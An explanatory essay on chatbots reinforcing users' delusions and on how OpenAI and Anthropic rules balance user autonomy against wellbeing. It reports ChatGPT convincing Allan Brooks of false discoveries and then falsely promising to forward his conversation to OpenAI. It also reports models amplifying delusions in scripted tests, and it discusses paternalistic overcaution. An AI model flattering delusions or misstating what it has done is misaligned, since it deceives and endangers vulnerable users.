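Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent much of May 2025 in a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Brooks began to break free after he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the conversation and replied that they were almost certainly false. When he realised what had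 happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation to OpenAI for review.

The best controlled measurement from 2025 of how often this happens is probably that of Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, who ran 16 scripted conversations with each of eight models. Over 12 turns, the imaginary user became more deluded and moved towards doing something harmful. On a scale from 0 (grounding the user in reality) to 2 (amplifying the delusion), the models averaged 0.91. They offered help or a warning in about 37% of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They did worse when the user only hinted at the danger.

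Scripted users can't change their minds, so the test doesn't show whether a better reply would have helped. It also penalises only one kind of error, so a chatbot that doubted every improbable statement would do very well, even though it would have disbelieved the man in Munich who really was related to the Soviet leader. A fairer test would mix delusions with strange but true stories and unusual religious beliefs.

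In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, though many would have had such symptoms without a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of conversations with Claude, found severe risks to a user's beliefs or independence in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly than others, so training on those ratings could make the problem worse.

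OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the change reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The figure covers emotional distress in general, not just delusions, and an 80% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. OpenAI also set the standards itself, and the clinicians who graded replies for the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. In 2025, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to voice its concern openly when a user shows signs of mania or psychosis, without reinforcing the beliefs or talking down to the person. A chatbot can do this and still accept that the user is frightened, just as a listener could believe that Rai Waddingham was afraid without believing in the hidden cameras.

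### Rules about a user's own judgment

Both companies also publish rules about how far their models should respect a user's judgment when nothing suggests psychosis. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its description of how models should behave had been reorganised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

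Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on endorsement, in which OpenAI says it wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or more time for thought. For example, a model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her actual decision. OpenAI warns that a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

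Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT to write a message turning down another Friday invitation. It could remind her that last week she said she missed her colleagues. If she still wants to refuse, it should write the message. The rule lets the model use a guess about Ruth's reward to start a conversation, but not to overrule her.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and uses it in training. Anthropic's summary gives the central aim as making Claude a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". Lawfare counts at least fourteen values that Claude must weigh against each other, including individual wellbeing and people's "autonomy and right to self-determination", and complains that the list is in no particular order. The constitution does give some guidance on how to balance them. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally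 lean towards the user's autonomy. It should also avoid encouraging reliance on itself that the user would not endorse on reflection.

In an ordinary case like Ruth's, the two approaches would probably produce the same reply. OpenAI's rule is easier to check, because an auditor can see whether the model raised its concern and then did as the user asked. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for cases where a person's condition may be distorting her judgment, but the result then depends on how Claude weighs the values, and so partly on the views of the condition it absorbed in training. OpenAI's models need judgment in such cases too, because minimising harm is another of the five values. If a woman who has had anorexia asks for a strict diet, both companies' models have to decide whether her request expresses her own view or the illness. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in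 OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases like this one.

Both companies' rules concern the individual user, who may disagree with the rest of her group. Rizvi and colleagues cite research in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred terms like "autistic person" to "person with autism". Given this finding, a chatbot can reasonably say "autistic person" to a user who hasn't stated a preference, but it should say "person with autism" to a user who prefers that term.
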